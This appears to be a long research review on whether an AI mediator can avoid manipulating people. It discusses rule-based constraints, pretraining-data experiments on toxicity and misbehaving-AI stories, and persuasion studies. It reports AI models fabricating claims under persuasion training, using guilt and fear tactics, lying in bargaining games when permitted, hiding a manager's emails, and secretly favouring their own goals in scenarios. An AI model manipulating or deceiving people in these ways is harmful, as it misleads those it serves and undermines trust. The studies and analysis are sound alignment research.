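Suppose a treaty would save the lower town 40 million in a severe drought, but the town would have to drop a lawsuit that would bring in 10 million if it won. The negotiator thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a drought and a 50 percent chance of winning. She therefore values the treaty at 4 million and the lawsuit at 5 million, and plans to refuse. The real chances are 20 percent and 90 percent, which makes the treaty worth 8 million and the lawsuit 9 million. She is right to refuse, although she has both chances wrong.

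The mediator now tells her the true chance of a drought and says nothing about the lawsuit. She compares 8 million with 5 million and signs. Everything the mediator said was true, and her beliefs are now more accurate, but her decision has gone from right to wrong. Neither a rule against false statements nor a rule that the listener's beliefs must become more accurate can prevent this.

Misleading implication is another problem. If the mediator says, "The upper town has kept to its limit this year," the negotiator may infer that the town exceeded its limit in other years, even if it never has. A rule forbidding such remarks would have to cover what listeners are likely to infer, and whoever applied it would need a model of the listener.

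A rule to present both sides would help with the lawsuit if someone recognised the lawsuit as part of the other side. But the mediator could obey the rule by giving a strong argument for the treaty and a weak one against it. To prevent this, the rule would have to require the strongest arguments on each side. Applying it would take judgement about the dispute, though not necessarily about the negotiator's weaknesses.

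The order of the considerations is easier to deal with. Six considerations can appear in 720 orders, and a mediator aiming for signatures could choose the one most likely to produce a signature. The developers could prevent this by having the program shuffle the list, which requires no understanding of manipulation. But the shuffled order may still sway the negotiator. Shuffling also makes some explanations worse, because people need to know what a guaranteed minimum is before they can judge its price.

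The strictest option is to let the mediator use only approved messages, which the developers have tested on people. This could work well for a standard summary of a treaty's effects in wet, average and dry years, but it works less well for a conversation. With 12 approved messages and 10 turns, there are about 62 billion possible sequences, and some could manipulate people even though each message is harmless by itself. For example, the mediator could nag the negotiator by repeating an approved reminder at every turn. A limit on repetition would stop that, but the mediator would still have no answer when the negotiator asked something nobody had anticipated.

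A rule requiring the mediator to disclose its influence must also specify what to disclose. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks what must not stay hidden: the intended result, the psychological mechanism or the way the message came about. If it is the last of these, any undeclared AI-generated influence would be manipulative. A label saying "written by AI" would satisfy this version of the rule, but the negotiator still wouldn't know why she was looking at a riverbed.

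Rules can still reduce manipulation. *CogManip* found that instructions emphasising compliance tended to reduce the more serious kinds, whereas instructions that set a goal could lead models to replace open tactics with less obvious emotional ones. This fits the general weakness of rules, which is that a system under pressure to get a result will look for tactics they don't cover. A mediator with no stake in getting a signature has much less reason to look for them. Fixed rules and indifferent aims therefore work better together than either alone, although a mediator with both could still accidentally frighten someone in a way the rules don't cover.

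### Penalising all changes to a person's values

Max Harms, another AI safety researcher, proposes a much broader restriction in *Formal Faux Corrigibility* (2024), which Byrnes discusses. Harms says he doesn't know how to formally distinguish good counsel from manipulation, so as a stopgap he suggests penalising an AI for both. The penalty would depend on how much a person's values differed from what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Harms himself calls this a bad choice, because it would discourage an AI even from talking to people about the history of philosophy.

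Byrnes thought this understated the problem, since even plain facts can change what someone wants. Harms replied that he meant only terminal values, the things people want for their own sake, and not the plans they make to get them. An AI could change his plan to go to a shop by telling him it was closed. But it shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes then amended his post to say that he might have overstated the objection. He still had no idea how to give the kind of AI he studies a goal that depends on such an abstract distinction.

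Harms's reply makes the stopgap much more practical. The mediator could explain the new reservoir, correct the negotiator's estimates and tell her about the lawsuit, since all of this affects only her plans. The stopgap would still have serious drawbacks, though. Disputes often end because people start to care about the other side. If an orchard owner describes trees that his grandmother planted, the lower town's council may come to want the orchards to survive. A good mediator might arrange for the council to hear him, but the stopgap would penalise the mediator for doing so.

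It would also miss much manipulation. Forged flow data would change the negotiator's plans but not her terminal values. The photograph is hard to classify, because an hour of panic might change how much she cares about security or only how likely she thinks a drought is. The stopgap would therefore need at least an additional rule about honesty.

Harms's penalty also differs from a path-specific objective because it gives an AI a reason to keep a person's values near the baseline. Farquhar and colleagues want a system to have no incentive to control the delicate part of the world, either to change it or to keep it constant. Harms allows that the AI might tell the story about pigs if this counteracted some other pressure and brought him closer to what he would have valued without it. By the same logic, if the council had begun to care about the orchards because of the mediator, the mediator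 would have a reason to talk them out of it.

Byrnes considers a different baseline, which is what people would conclude if they could reflect under good conditions for as long as they wanted. An AI would be giving people counsel if it moved them towards that conclusion and manipulating them if it moved them away from it. This would allow conversations about philosophy, and perhaps about pigs. But nobody can observe that conclusion, and he isn't sure it is well defined. An AI that was confident about where the negotiator's reflections would lead might also treat that as permission to hurry her there.

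### Trying to reveal reasons

On Klenk's account of manipulation, a speaker who chooses each message because it reveals reasons doesn't manipulate anyone. Developers could therefore give the mediator the aim of revealing reasons, instead of giving it something to avoid.

Klenk argues that designers who start from different definitions of manipulation will probably build different systems. He gives the example of a digital health assistant that looks at someone's recent purchases and tells them, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." If manipulation is hidden influence, the designers might fix this by having the assistant explain that it had seen the order and was trying to change the person's diet. That disclosure isn't enough if manipulation is indifference to reasons. The assistant would have to choose its message because it shows the person why they might eat differently,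 for example by saying how much salt the meal contained.

He also warns against using a very broad definition just to be safe, because too many influences would then count as manipulation and designers would face too many requirements. The same worry applies to his own definition.

Klenk suggests testing whether a system chooses messages for the right reason by comparing the method it used with the one it would have chosen to reveal reasons. The mediator's developers could run it twice on the same case, asking it once to get an agreement and once to show the negotiator what reasons she has. If it chose the photograph the first time and the chart the second, they would know it hadn't chosen the photograph to reveal reasons. The comparison wouldn't catch Gorin's politician, who gives voters good arguments only to win votes, because her speeches would be the same in both runs.

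Klenk's account raises a difficulty for the argument that reliable avoidance requires a model of manipulation. A mediator might always try to reveal reasons but be a poor judge of people. It tells a frightened councillor about the nine days of water because it wants her to see the risk, and she panics. On Klenk's account it hasn't manipulated her, and it never will as long as it keeps trying to reveal reasons. It can therefore avoid manipulation reliably without being able to recognise it. But the councillor is no better off than if it had frightened her on purpose. Anyone who accepts Klenk's definition will want the mediator to succeed at revealing reasons as well as to try.

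*Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024), which tries to combine Klenk's view with Susser and colleagues', comes closer to requiring this. It counts some influence as manipulative when the person behind it has planned the outcome but neglected to consider how the means may affect the target. A mediator that had to consider those effects would need to know a lot about how people react.

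Klenk leaves open what it takes to reveal a reason to someone, but it seems to require some knowledge of the mistakes listeners make. Suppose the mediator says that a severe drought happens once in a hundred years. Many people will conclude that they needn't worry about one during a 30-year treaty. But if the chance is 1 percent each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one severe drought in 30 years is about 26 percent. A mediator that knows about this mistake will give the 30-year figure, while a manipulator that wanted the negotiator to reject a guaranteed supply would say only that such droughts happen once in a hundred years.

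The mediator doesn't have to know every such mistake in advance. It could ask the negotiator to explain the risk in her own words and correct her if she got it wrong. But it would still have to recognise the misunderstanding in her answer and find a better explanation. It could do this without the word "manipulation" or a list of forbidden tactics.

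## Whether training on bad conduct helps a model avoid it

If a system needs a model of manipulation to avoid manipulating people, one trained without any text about manipulation should recognise it less well and avoid it less reliably. Researchers can test this kind of prediction by changing the text used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Nearly all the experiments so far concern toxic text (insults, threats and obscenity) or dangerous scientific knowledge rather than manipulation, and they used models far smaller than today's best. They give the prediction some support, although training on text about bad conduct seems to help little by itself.

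### Toxic text

Developers often filter toxic text out of training data because models imitate what they read. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) compared 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on different selections of text. Models trained on more heavily filtered text wrote less toxic text but were also worse at identifying toxicity, even after further training on labelled examples. The models best at identifying it were trained with a reverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

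The loss in a model's ability to recognize toxic language could be small. When the researchers left books, which contain a lot of toxic language, out of the training data, toxic output fell by about 6 percent relative to the baseline and recognition fell by about 1 percent. A developer who cared mainly about what the model writes might accept that loss.

However, the loss may matter more once developers try to make a model less toxic. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a largely unmoderated online forum. The 4chan text made up 0 to 25 percent of the total. They then "steered" the models by shifting their internal activity away from toxicity as they wrote.

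Steering relies on language models representing many concepts roughly as directions in a space of internal activity. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure a concept's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other concept's. A value of 0 means the directions are at right angles, and 1 means they lie along the same line. In a toy model that had to fit 12 features into 4 dimensions, rare features were the most entangled, and adding more examples of them made them more distinct.

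If the directions for toxicity and bluntness have a cosine of 0.8, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 units away from bluntness, which it may need. With a cosine of 0.3, the same push reduces bluntness by only 0.3 units. A more distinct toxicity direction therefore lets developers suppress toxicity with less damage to the model's other traits.

Olmo seemed to work the same way. Simple classifiers that read its internal activity distinguished toxic from harmless text about 1 percentage point more accurately, on average, in the model trained on 25 percent 4chan data than in the clean one. That model also had more components that were especially good at this task, and steering uses only the best components. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10 percent 4chan data. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on two standard sets of prompts, and a higher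 prediction error means more damage to general ability.

| Model | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no steering | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, no steering | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

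The rows for weak steering are the best evidence, because weak steering made the 4chan model much less toxic while damaging it about as much as the clean model. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model more than the clean one, so the two rows for strong steering exaggerate the benefit of training on 4chan data.

The benefit peaked at about 10 percent 4chan text. Above that, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's. Li and colleagues think developers would have to find the right amount for their own models by experiment. The benefit also depended on the detoxification method. Training on pairs of better and worse answers lowered the ToxiGen score to 38.9 in the clean model, 27.5 with 10 percent 4chan text and 26.9 with 15 percent. The 4chan text helped very little when models were trained on good answers alone.

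These results partly support the argument, because training on toxic text made the models better at representing toxicity, and developers could then use those representations to suppress it. But without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic. Someone could presumably also make it toxic more easily by steering it in the opposite direction. A direction that reveals bad conduct also does not always control it, as *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports for deception.

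### Explaining what is wrong

Posts on 4chan contain plenty of abuse but rarely any explanation of what is wrong with it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful web pages to include such explanations. For example, a page displaying a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The researchers pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on various mixtures of text, gave them all the same safety training, and then trained them on school mathematics problems. This last step tends to weaken safeguards even though the problems are harmless.

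A model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8 percent of harmful requests, while one pretrained on only the safest text complied with 43.8 percent. Adding the rewritten pages to the safe text lowered the rate to 33.6 percent. Adding examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1 percent, and adding moral lessons based on the harmful material lowered it to 20.0 percent. Training on only the safest text was therefore somewhat worse than training on unfiltered text, and both were much worse than training that included explanations of the harmful material. The last two additions also taught the models how to respond, so knowledge of bad conduct can't account for all of the improvement.

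In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, a follow-up involving several of the same researchers, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when models first saw this material. Straight after pretraining, the models that never saw it were the least safe. Those that saw it from the beginning distinguished safe from harmful text most clearly in their internal activity. But when the models wrote in the ordinary way, the safest were those that first saw it after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining.

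Pretraining had taught the early starters to predict a warning tag in harmful passages, and they did best when a special procedure used those predictions. At each step, the procedure dropped the half of the possible continuations that the model rated most likely to be followed by the tag. As with steering, clear recognition of harm seems to have helped most when something acted on it.

### Knowledge and tendencies

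Leaving material out of training works much better for keeping dangerous knowledge from a model. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed the 8 to 9 percent of training documents that contained several terms related to biological threats, and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models did badly on questions about the removed topics, with no measurable loss of other abilities. They also resisted relearning the material during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text.

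O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering out scientific knowledge works when filtering out toxic text often doesn't. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so a model that hasn't read them can't easily work it out. Tendencies such as writing toxic text or going along with harmful requests don't require precise knowledge, so removing documents doesn't prevent them. A model may also have to understand the conduct to resist it. They present this explanation as speculation, but it fits the experiments with toxic text.

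On this view, manipulation looks more like a tendency. Guilt trips and flattery appear in novels, advertisements and accounts of family quarrels, so removing a small set of documents would not filter them out. Many of the facts a manipulator needs are about the listener, and the river mediator learns those during its sessions. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. A mediator that had read nothing about manipulation could likewise use what the negotiator told it about the summer when the taps ran dry.

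In one experiment that seems to contradict the prediction, a model could recognise and avoid a subject it knew almost nothing about. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical words and phrases from the training text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on medical exams, but a simple classifier applied to their internal activity could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well as in an unfiltered model. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions, the most thoroughly filtered one refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without starting to refuse many ordinary questions.

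Rathi and Radford think these models were mainly distinguishing familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The filtered models' trouble telling neurology from infectious disease supports this, since both subjects were unfamiliar. Toxic text is different because it consists largely of words that a model has also seen in harmless contexts.

The same is true of manipulation, probably to a greater degree. A remark that the lower town came within nine days of running out of water uses ordinary words, whether it informs a councillor or panics her. So an AI mediator that had never read about manipulation couldn't recognize it by its unfamiliarity. It could learn to refuse whole subjects, such as drought, but then it couldn't mediate a dispute about water.

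### Stories about misbehaving AI

A model that reads about bad conduct might also imitate it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about misbehaving AI has this effect. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models and gave them thousands of scenarios, each with a good option and a bad one. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option. The researchers based the added documents, which were stories, articles and other texts, on the first set of scenarios but not the second.

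| Pretraining text | Bad choices, first set | Bad choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Filtering out discussion of AI made the model choose the bad option less often, which is evidence against a simple version of the prediction. But the filter removed both favourable and unfavourable discussion. A model choosing at random would also score 50 percent, so it is hard to tell how well the models that scored near 50 percent understood the choices.

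Adding about 1 percent of text about good conduct worked much better than removing text about bad conduct, and doing both worked about as well as adding the good text alone. But the good documents often describe an AI that considers a bad action and decides against it, so the best-behaved model was also trained on a great deal of text about bad conduct. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model probably lacked information about what could go wrong in such situations. The comparison therefore doesn't show that good examples would help without any account of what to avoid.

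All four models then received the same post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave safely. When prompted for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose badly 34 percent of the time in the first set, compared with 9 percent for the model given good examples. The model given extra stories of misbehaviour now did better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. This resembles the 4chan result, where exposure made the model worse until developers trained or steered it. But in other versions of the experiment, which added the bad stories late in pretraining, some of the harm lasted.

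Early exposure to bad conduct can also make later training more dangerous. In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad conduct, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes small models trained on artificial tasks with varying shares of bad examples in pretraining. On the harder tasks, early exposure seemed to build representations that allowed bad behaviour later learned in one narrow area to spread to others. Tice and colleagues found that their good examples didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

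It isn't clear how common this problem is. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication that found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. One way to limit it is to include an explicit request for the bad behaviour in the training examples, so that the model learns to associate the behaviour with being asked. According to the same paper, this made 2 of 6 models more willing to misbehave on request. A mediator trained this way could guilt-trip people less often unprompted but be more willing to do it when a client asks.

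### Recognition under pressure to persuade

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) describe the closest experiment to manipulation. Two open models, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, played the prosecutor in historical cases from London's Old Bailey court. Another model played a juror, and the prosecutor's reward depended on how much it raised the juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. After 100 steps of training against a stubborn juror, the prosecutors went from about one fabricated claim per case to more than six. The researchers also showed them the same claims before and after training, and they were worse at recognising fabrications afterwards.

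Wei and colleagues then trained the prosecutors to recognise fabrications while still rewarding persuasion. The prosecutors learned to recognise them almost perfectly, but used about as many fabrications, threats and similar tactics as before. When the reward instead included a penalty for these tactics, the prosecutors used less than half as many, even though they became no better at recognising fabrications. They also became less persuasive than prosecutors trained without the penalty.

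The argument treats recognition as necessary but not sufficient, so it is consistent with the finding that recognition didn't lead to avoidance. The effect of the penalty is harder to reconcile with it, because the prosecutors behaved better without recognising more. But another model had to read each case and label the tactics to apply the penalty, so the recognition happened outside the prosecutor. The penalty also worked best on coercive tactics, such as telling the juror to update her belief, which a model may be able to avoid by changing its wording. Distorting the facts was harder to train away. A prosecutor that uses half as many such tactics is also still far from avoiding them reliably.

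The recognition test was also easier than a mediator's task. A prosecutor can check a claim against the case file without knowing anything about the juror, but a mediator has to judge how a true statement will affect a particular listener.

### An experiment that would test the argument

No published study appears to have varied how much manipulative dialogue a model reads and then measured both how well it recognises manipulation and how often it manipulates. Such a study could give otherwise identical models different additions to their pretraining text, in equal amounts:

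| Added text | What it would help to test |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations on other subjects | The effect of extra training alone |
| Manipulative conversations | Raw exposure |
| The same conversations, with explanations of what is wrong | Exposure with understanding |
| Honest conversations about similar disputes | Good examples alone |
| Honest conversations in which the speaker considers a manipulative tactic and rejects it | Good examples that also describe the bad |

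The last two rows would test separately what Tice and colleagues combined in their good documents. The first is a control, because almost any further training can weaken a model's restraint. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) uses a similar control for emergent misalignment, comparing models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code. The researchers should also vary the amount of added text, since the benefit of exposure might peak as it did with 4chan data.

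Adding text to a model's training takes fairly little computing. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples only in the last 1 percent of pretraining worked nearly as well after post-training as adding them throughout. But a model already trained on ordinary text isn't ignorant of manipulation. To test the effect of ignorance, researchers would have to filter the text from the start and pretrain new models, which took Tice and colleagues about 20,000 hours of processor time per model. Even then, some manipulation would get through the filter, and the model might learn from it. Rathi and Radford point out that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned basic French from scraps of it in English documents.

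All the models would then receive the same training to be helpful and not to manipulate. To test whether the models recognize manipulation, the researchers could show them pairs of cases with identical words but different listeners, such as the remark about the nine days made to a calm councillor and to a frightened one. Familiarity with the words wouldn't help a model tell the two cases apart. Some cases should come from each model's own drafts, in case it misses manipulation there.

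The researchers could measure how often the models use manipulation by having them talk to simulated negotiators. Akbulut and colleagues generated similar dialogues, asking the model to persuade a simulated participant in some and only to help the participant decide in others. The researchers would need more than one task, because *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* found no stable tendency to manipulate across 13,590 scenarios in six settings. They would also have to check how well the negotiators understood the treaty afterwards, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by saying nothing useful.

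A study would need about 430 conversations per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 10 to 5 percent in the share of manipulative conversations, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Two models trained on the same text can also behave differently by chance, which is a reason to train several on each mixture, although that would be more expensive. Li and colleagues trained two per mixture, and Tice and colleagues could afford only one.

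If the argument is right, the models that had read least about manipulation should confuse the paired cases more often than the others. They should also manipulate more, or be less helpful, particularly in disputes unlike those in their training. If they did as well as the others, that would show an AI doesn't need many examples of manipulation. It might still need a model of manipulation, which it could have worked out from what it knew about people and good reasoning.

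The researchers should also instruct every model to manipulate the negotiators and measure how well it succeeds. If the models that were best at recognising manipulation were also best at manipulating, the training that helped them avoid manipulation would have made them more dangerous if misused.

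## Whether the ability to manipulate and the willingness to do so come apart

If a system avoids manipulation because of its disposition, researchers should be able to measure how often it manipulates separately from how well it can, and to change the first without changing the second. Experiments on AI models mostly support this, although few measure both ability and willingness in the same model, and some kinds of training seem to change both.

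A low rate of successful manipulation doesn't show whether a system lacks the ability to manipulate or the willingness. Suppose two AI systems mediate between towns that share a river. The first tries to manipulate half of the negotiators it meets and succeeds with 10 percent of those. The second tries with 10 percent and succeeds with half of those. Each successfully manipulates 5 percent of all negotiators. If an upgrade makes the first as skilled as the second, its rate rises to 25 percent. The second reaches the same rate if its restraint weakens until it tries as often as the first. The towns would need different precautions for each mediator, and they couldn't choose them just by counting manipulated negotiators.

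### One model with two sets of instructions

Akbulut and colleagues measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and, separately, how much it influenced people. Their nine experiments covered public policy, investment and health. Participants first gave an opinion from 0 to 100, for example on how to divide money between a safe fund and a risky one. About a third then read one-sided arguments on cards, while the others discussed the question with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges.

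In all these conversations, the model had a hidden goal: to push the person towards one of the options. In about half, the researchers also told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In the rest, they didn't ask for these tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. Afterwards, people gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

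Another AI model searched the public policy conversations for eight tactics, which the researchers call "cues". These cues include appeals to guilt or fear, attacks on outsiders, false promises and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 percent of the tested model's replies when it had instructions to use them, and in 8.8 percent when it had only the hidden goal. The model's abilities were the same in both cases, so changing its instructions was enough to make it use cues more than three times as often.

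The extra cues had little visible effect on people's opinions about public policy. Both versions of the model were better than the cards at strengthening existing opinions, getting people to change sides and getting them to sign a petition, but the two versions didn't differ significantly from each other. In the investment experiments, the version told to use cues was better at strengthening opinions, but not at changing them or getting people to invest their bonus. In the health experiments, it was better at getting people to change sides. The version with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions about health, possibly because those cards were presented as reviews from a focus group and were unusually convincing.

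A model can apparently drop most of its manipulative cues and, at least on public policy, still persuade people about as well. A mediator between the two towns might therefore lose few agreements by avoiding guilt and fear. But a difference that isn't statistically significant may still exist. If the three subjects had similar numbers of participants, each condition had roughly 1,100 people per subject, and fewer for each measure of opinion. The experiments could easily have missed a difference of 5 percentage points.

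The version with only a hidden goal also used cues fairly often. If cues occurred independently, 37 percent of its five-reply conversations would contain at least one, compared with 84 percent for the version told to use them. Both figures would be lower if cues cluster in certain conversations, as they probably do. Even so, the experiment compared fewer cues with more cues, rather than manipulation with no manipulation.

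Some cues may even have backfired. People were less likely to change their opinions in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them where it attacked outsiders or made people doubt their surroundings. None of the cues was significantly associated with what people did afterwards. These correlations are hard to interpret, because a model might appeal to fear when someone isn't being persuaded.

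### The effect of a hidden goal

The hidden goal limits what the comparison can show about honest persuasion. On Susser and colleagues' account, a model that secretly steers someone towards a risky fund may be manipulating her even if it never mentions guilt, fear or urgency. On Klenk's account, it manipulates her if it chooses its arguments because they work, whether or not they reveal reasons. Yet a reply that gave only accurate facts favouring one fund would count as having no cues. The 8.8 percent figure therefore covers only eight tactics, and the rate of manipulation could be much higher.

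No participant talked to a version of the model without a hidden goal. The experiments therefore can't show how often Gemini uses cues when it is only trying to help. They also can't show how much of its influence came from the goal rather than from its ability to hold a conversation, which the cards lacked.

A smaller experiment did include a model without a hidden goal. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to imagine making financial decisions, such as what to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options, talked to an AI assistant and rated them again. One assistant was meant to help them, one had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and one had that goal and a set of manipulation tactics from the psychological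 literature.

In the emotional decisions, people moved to a harmful option 12.8 percent of the time after talking to the helpful assistant, 42.3 percent after talking to the one with a hidden goal and 41.5 percent after talking to the one that also had the tactics. In the financial decisions, about 60 percent of people moved to a harmful option with either manipulative assistant, compared with 28 or 36 percent with the helpful one (the paper gives both figures). Most people found all three assistants helpful.

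Adding the tactics again made little difference compared with the large effect of adding the hidden goal. This fits the public policy results, but with 233 people spread over six groups, the experiment could have detected only a large effect of the tactics. The tactics do seem to have had some effect in the financial decisions, where the assistant that used them shifted people's ratings further. The helpful assistant also differed from the others in two ways, since it had no secret and was not promoting anything harmful.

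To separate these effects, researchers could give a mediator the goal of getting better terms for the upper town. Half of the negotiators would know about the goal, and within each half the mediator could use guilt and fear with some people but not with others. If most of the influence disappeared once people knew the goal, disclosure would protect them better than a ban on tactics. If it remained, the towns should worry more about whom the mediator is working for. In either case, a filter that looked only for the eight cues would miss much of what influenced people in these two studies.

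### Forbidding, permitting and penalising manipulation

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* shows more broadly how far instructions can change a model's conduct. In one of its six settings, two copies of the same model bargain over 100 tokens. Each has a private figure for how much it values the tokens and receives a share in proportion to the figure it states. If one copy's true figure is 1 and the other's is 99, the first gets one token when both are honest and 50 if it also claims 99. In one game, a copy with a true figure of 1 called for a fair and balanced outcome and then claimed 80.

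The researchers counted a claim as a lie if it exceeded the true figure by more than 10 percent. The table gives the share of games in which each model lied, as reported in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, averaged over games with and without a penalty for lying.

| Model | Manipulation forbidden | No instruction | Manipulation permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 6% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 41% | 59% |
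| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 47% | 53% |
| Grok 4 | 0% | 28% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 1% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 38% | 47% |

Every model could lie in this game and stopped when told to. The most striking case is Llama, which was almost perfectly honest without any instruction but lied in 39 percent of games once it had permission. A low rate of manipulation in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence of what a model will do for a client who wants it to manipulate people.

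Stating a higher number takes almost no skill, though, so these results show a change in willingness but don't measure how well the models can manipulate. The other party was also a copy of the same model rather than a person. Frightening a negotiator into a bad treaty takes more ability, and a model might be willing to try it but fail.

A prohibition also worked less well in some other settings. In one, the model sorted a manager's emails under hidden instructions to keep messages on a certain topic, such as billing complaints, away from her. Five of the models almost always complied with an explicit rule that the topic must never affect how they handled a message, but Llama still hid about a fifth more of the messages on that topic than of other messages. Claude hardly ever hid any, even with permission. GPT-5.5 hid a few when encouraged to be selfish but none when openly allowed to manipulate,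 perhaps because the open permission looked suspicious. There were only 36 inboxes for each model and instruction, so this last difference may be due to chance.

Penalties in the bargaining game changed the models' behavior for a different reason. When the penalty for a lie was larger than any possible gain from it, the five models trained to reason step by step almost stopped lying. Llama, the only one without such training, lied about as often as before. The researchers think Llama wasn't working out whether a lie would leave it better off. If so, the other five were responding to the size of the penalty, and a mediator like them would presumably start lying again if the penalty were reduced. A system that avoids an act because it is manipulative should avoid it whatever the penalty.

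Llama and Claude also had similar overall lie rates, at 9.5 and 11.9 percent. Instructions and penalties affected Claude less than they affected the other reasoning models. Penalties had no effect on Llama, but permission had a strong effect. An average over many conditions would make the two look equally trustworthy as mediators, even though the towns would have to protect themselves against different failures.

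### Whether willingness carries over between tasks

How willing a model is to manipulate seems to depend on the setting. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* ranked the six models by how much they manipulated in each of five settings when they had permission. It then compared the rankings for each pair of settings, where a correlation of 1 means they are the same and -1 means one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation across the ten pairs was 0.055, and four of the pairs were negative. If willingness to manipulate were a general trait of a model, the rankings should have been similar in every setting.

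However, rankings of six models are very noisy. A single pair would need a correlation of about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and none was above 0.55. The study is good evidence against a strong general trait, which should have raised the average correlation well above zero, but a weak one could still exist.

The scores also measured different things. In the debate setting, a model argued for a false claim against Claude and was scored on whether it shifted the beliefs of three AI jurors. This largely tests ability, since the model could not choose to argue the honest side. In the sales setting, a scripted buyer asked five factual questions about a product, and the score was the share of answers that were false or misleading, which mostly tests willingness. The model with the highest debate score had the lowest sales score, and the correlation between the two settings was -0.54. With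 only six models, this could easily be chance, but it is consistent with the best persuaders not always being the most willing to mislead.

A model's willingness to manipulate may also show only when the truth would hurt its goal. In the sales setting, product quality had more than three times as much effect as instructions on how often models misled the buyer, since a seller with a good product has nothing to hide. To learn whether the river mediator would mislead a council, its builders would have to test it with treaties that the council would reject if it understood them.

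A model's restraint can also depend on the form of a request. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) asked models to argue for 600 claims in conversations with a simulated user, and recorded whether each model tried to persuade the user, regardless of whether it succeeded. The claims ranged from harmless facts to harmful proposals, including acts of violence. Every model argued for the harmless claims. On the most harmful ones, some models nearly always refused, while Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried about 30 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o tried in 59 of 100 cases, but it refused every time the researchers directly asked for help with the same acts. It seems that GPT-4o's learned refusal to help with these acts did not extend to persuading someone else to commit them.

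These refusals came from models that could argue well for harmless claims, so a general inability to persuade can't explain them. The study counted attempts, not successes, so the models may still have been worse at arguing for harmful claims than for harmless ones. Kowal and colleagues also found that a version of GPT-4o with its trained restraint weakened refused almost none of the harmful requests and was as ready as before to argue for harmless claims.

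Developers can strengthen restraint too. In a later round of the same test, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that newer GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for extreme positions. Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any request, even though its rate of unprompted tactics was moderate, with cues in only 8.8 percent of its replies.

### Whether more capable models manipulate more

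Ability and willingness can be separable and still tend to increase together. *CogManip* compared 13 models in 1,000 simulated conversations, scoring each from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulative tactics. The four models with average totals above 30 were all among the five rated highest for general ability on a public leaderboard. The other model in the top five, GPT-5.4, had the second-highest general rating but a lower manipulation score.

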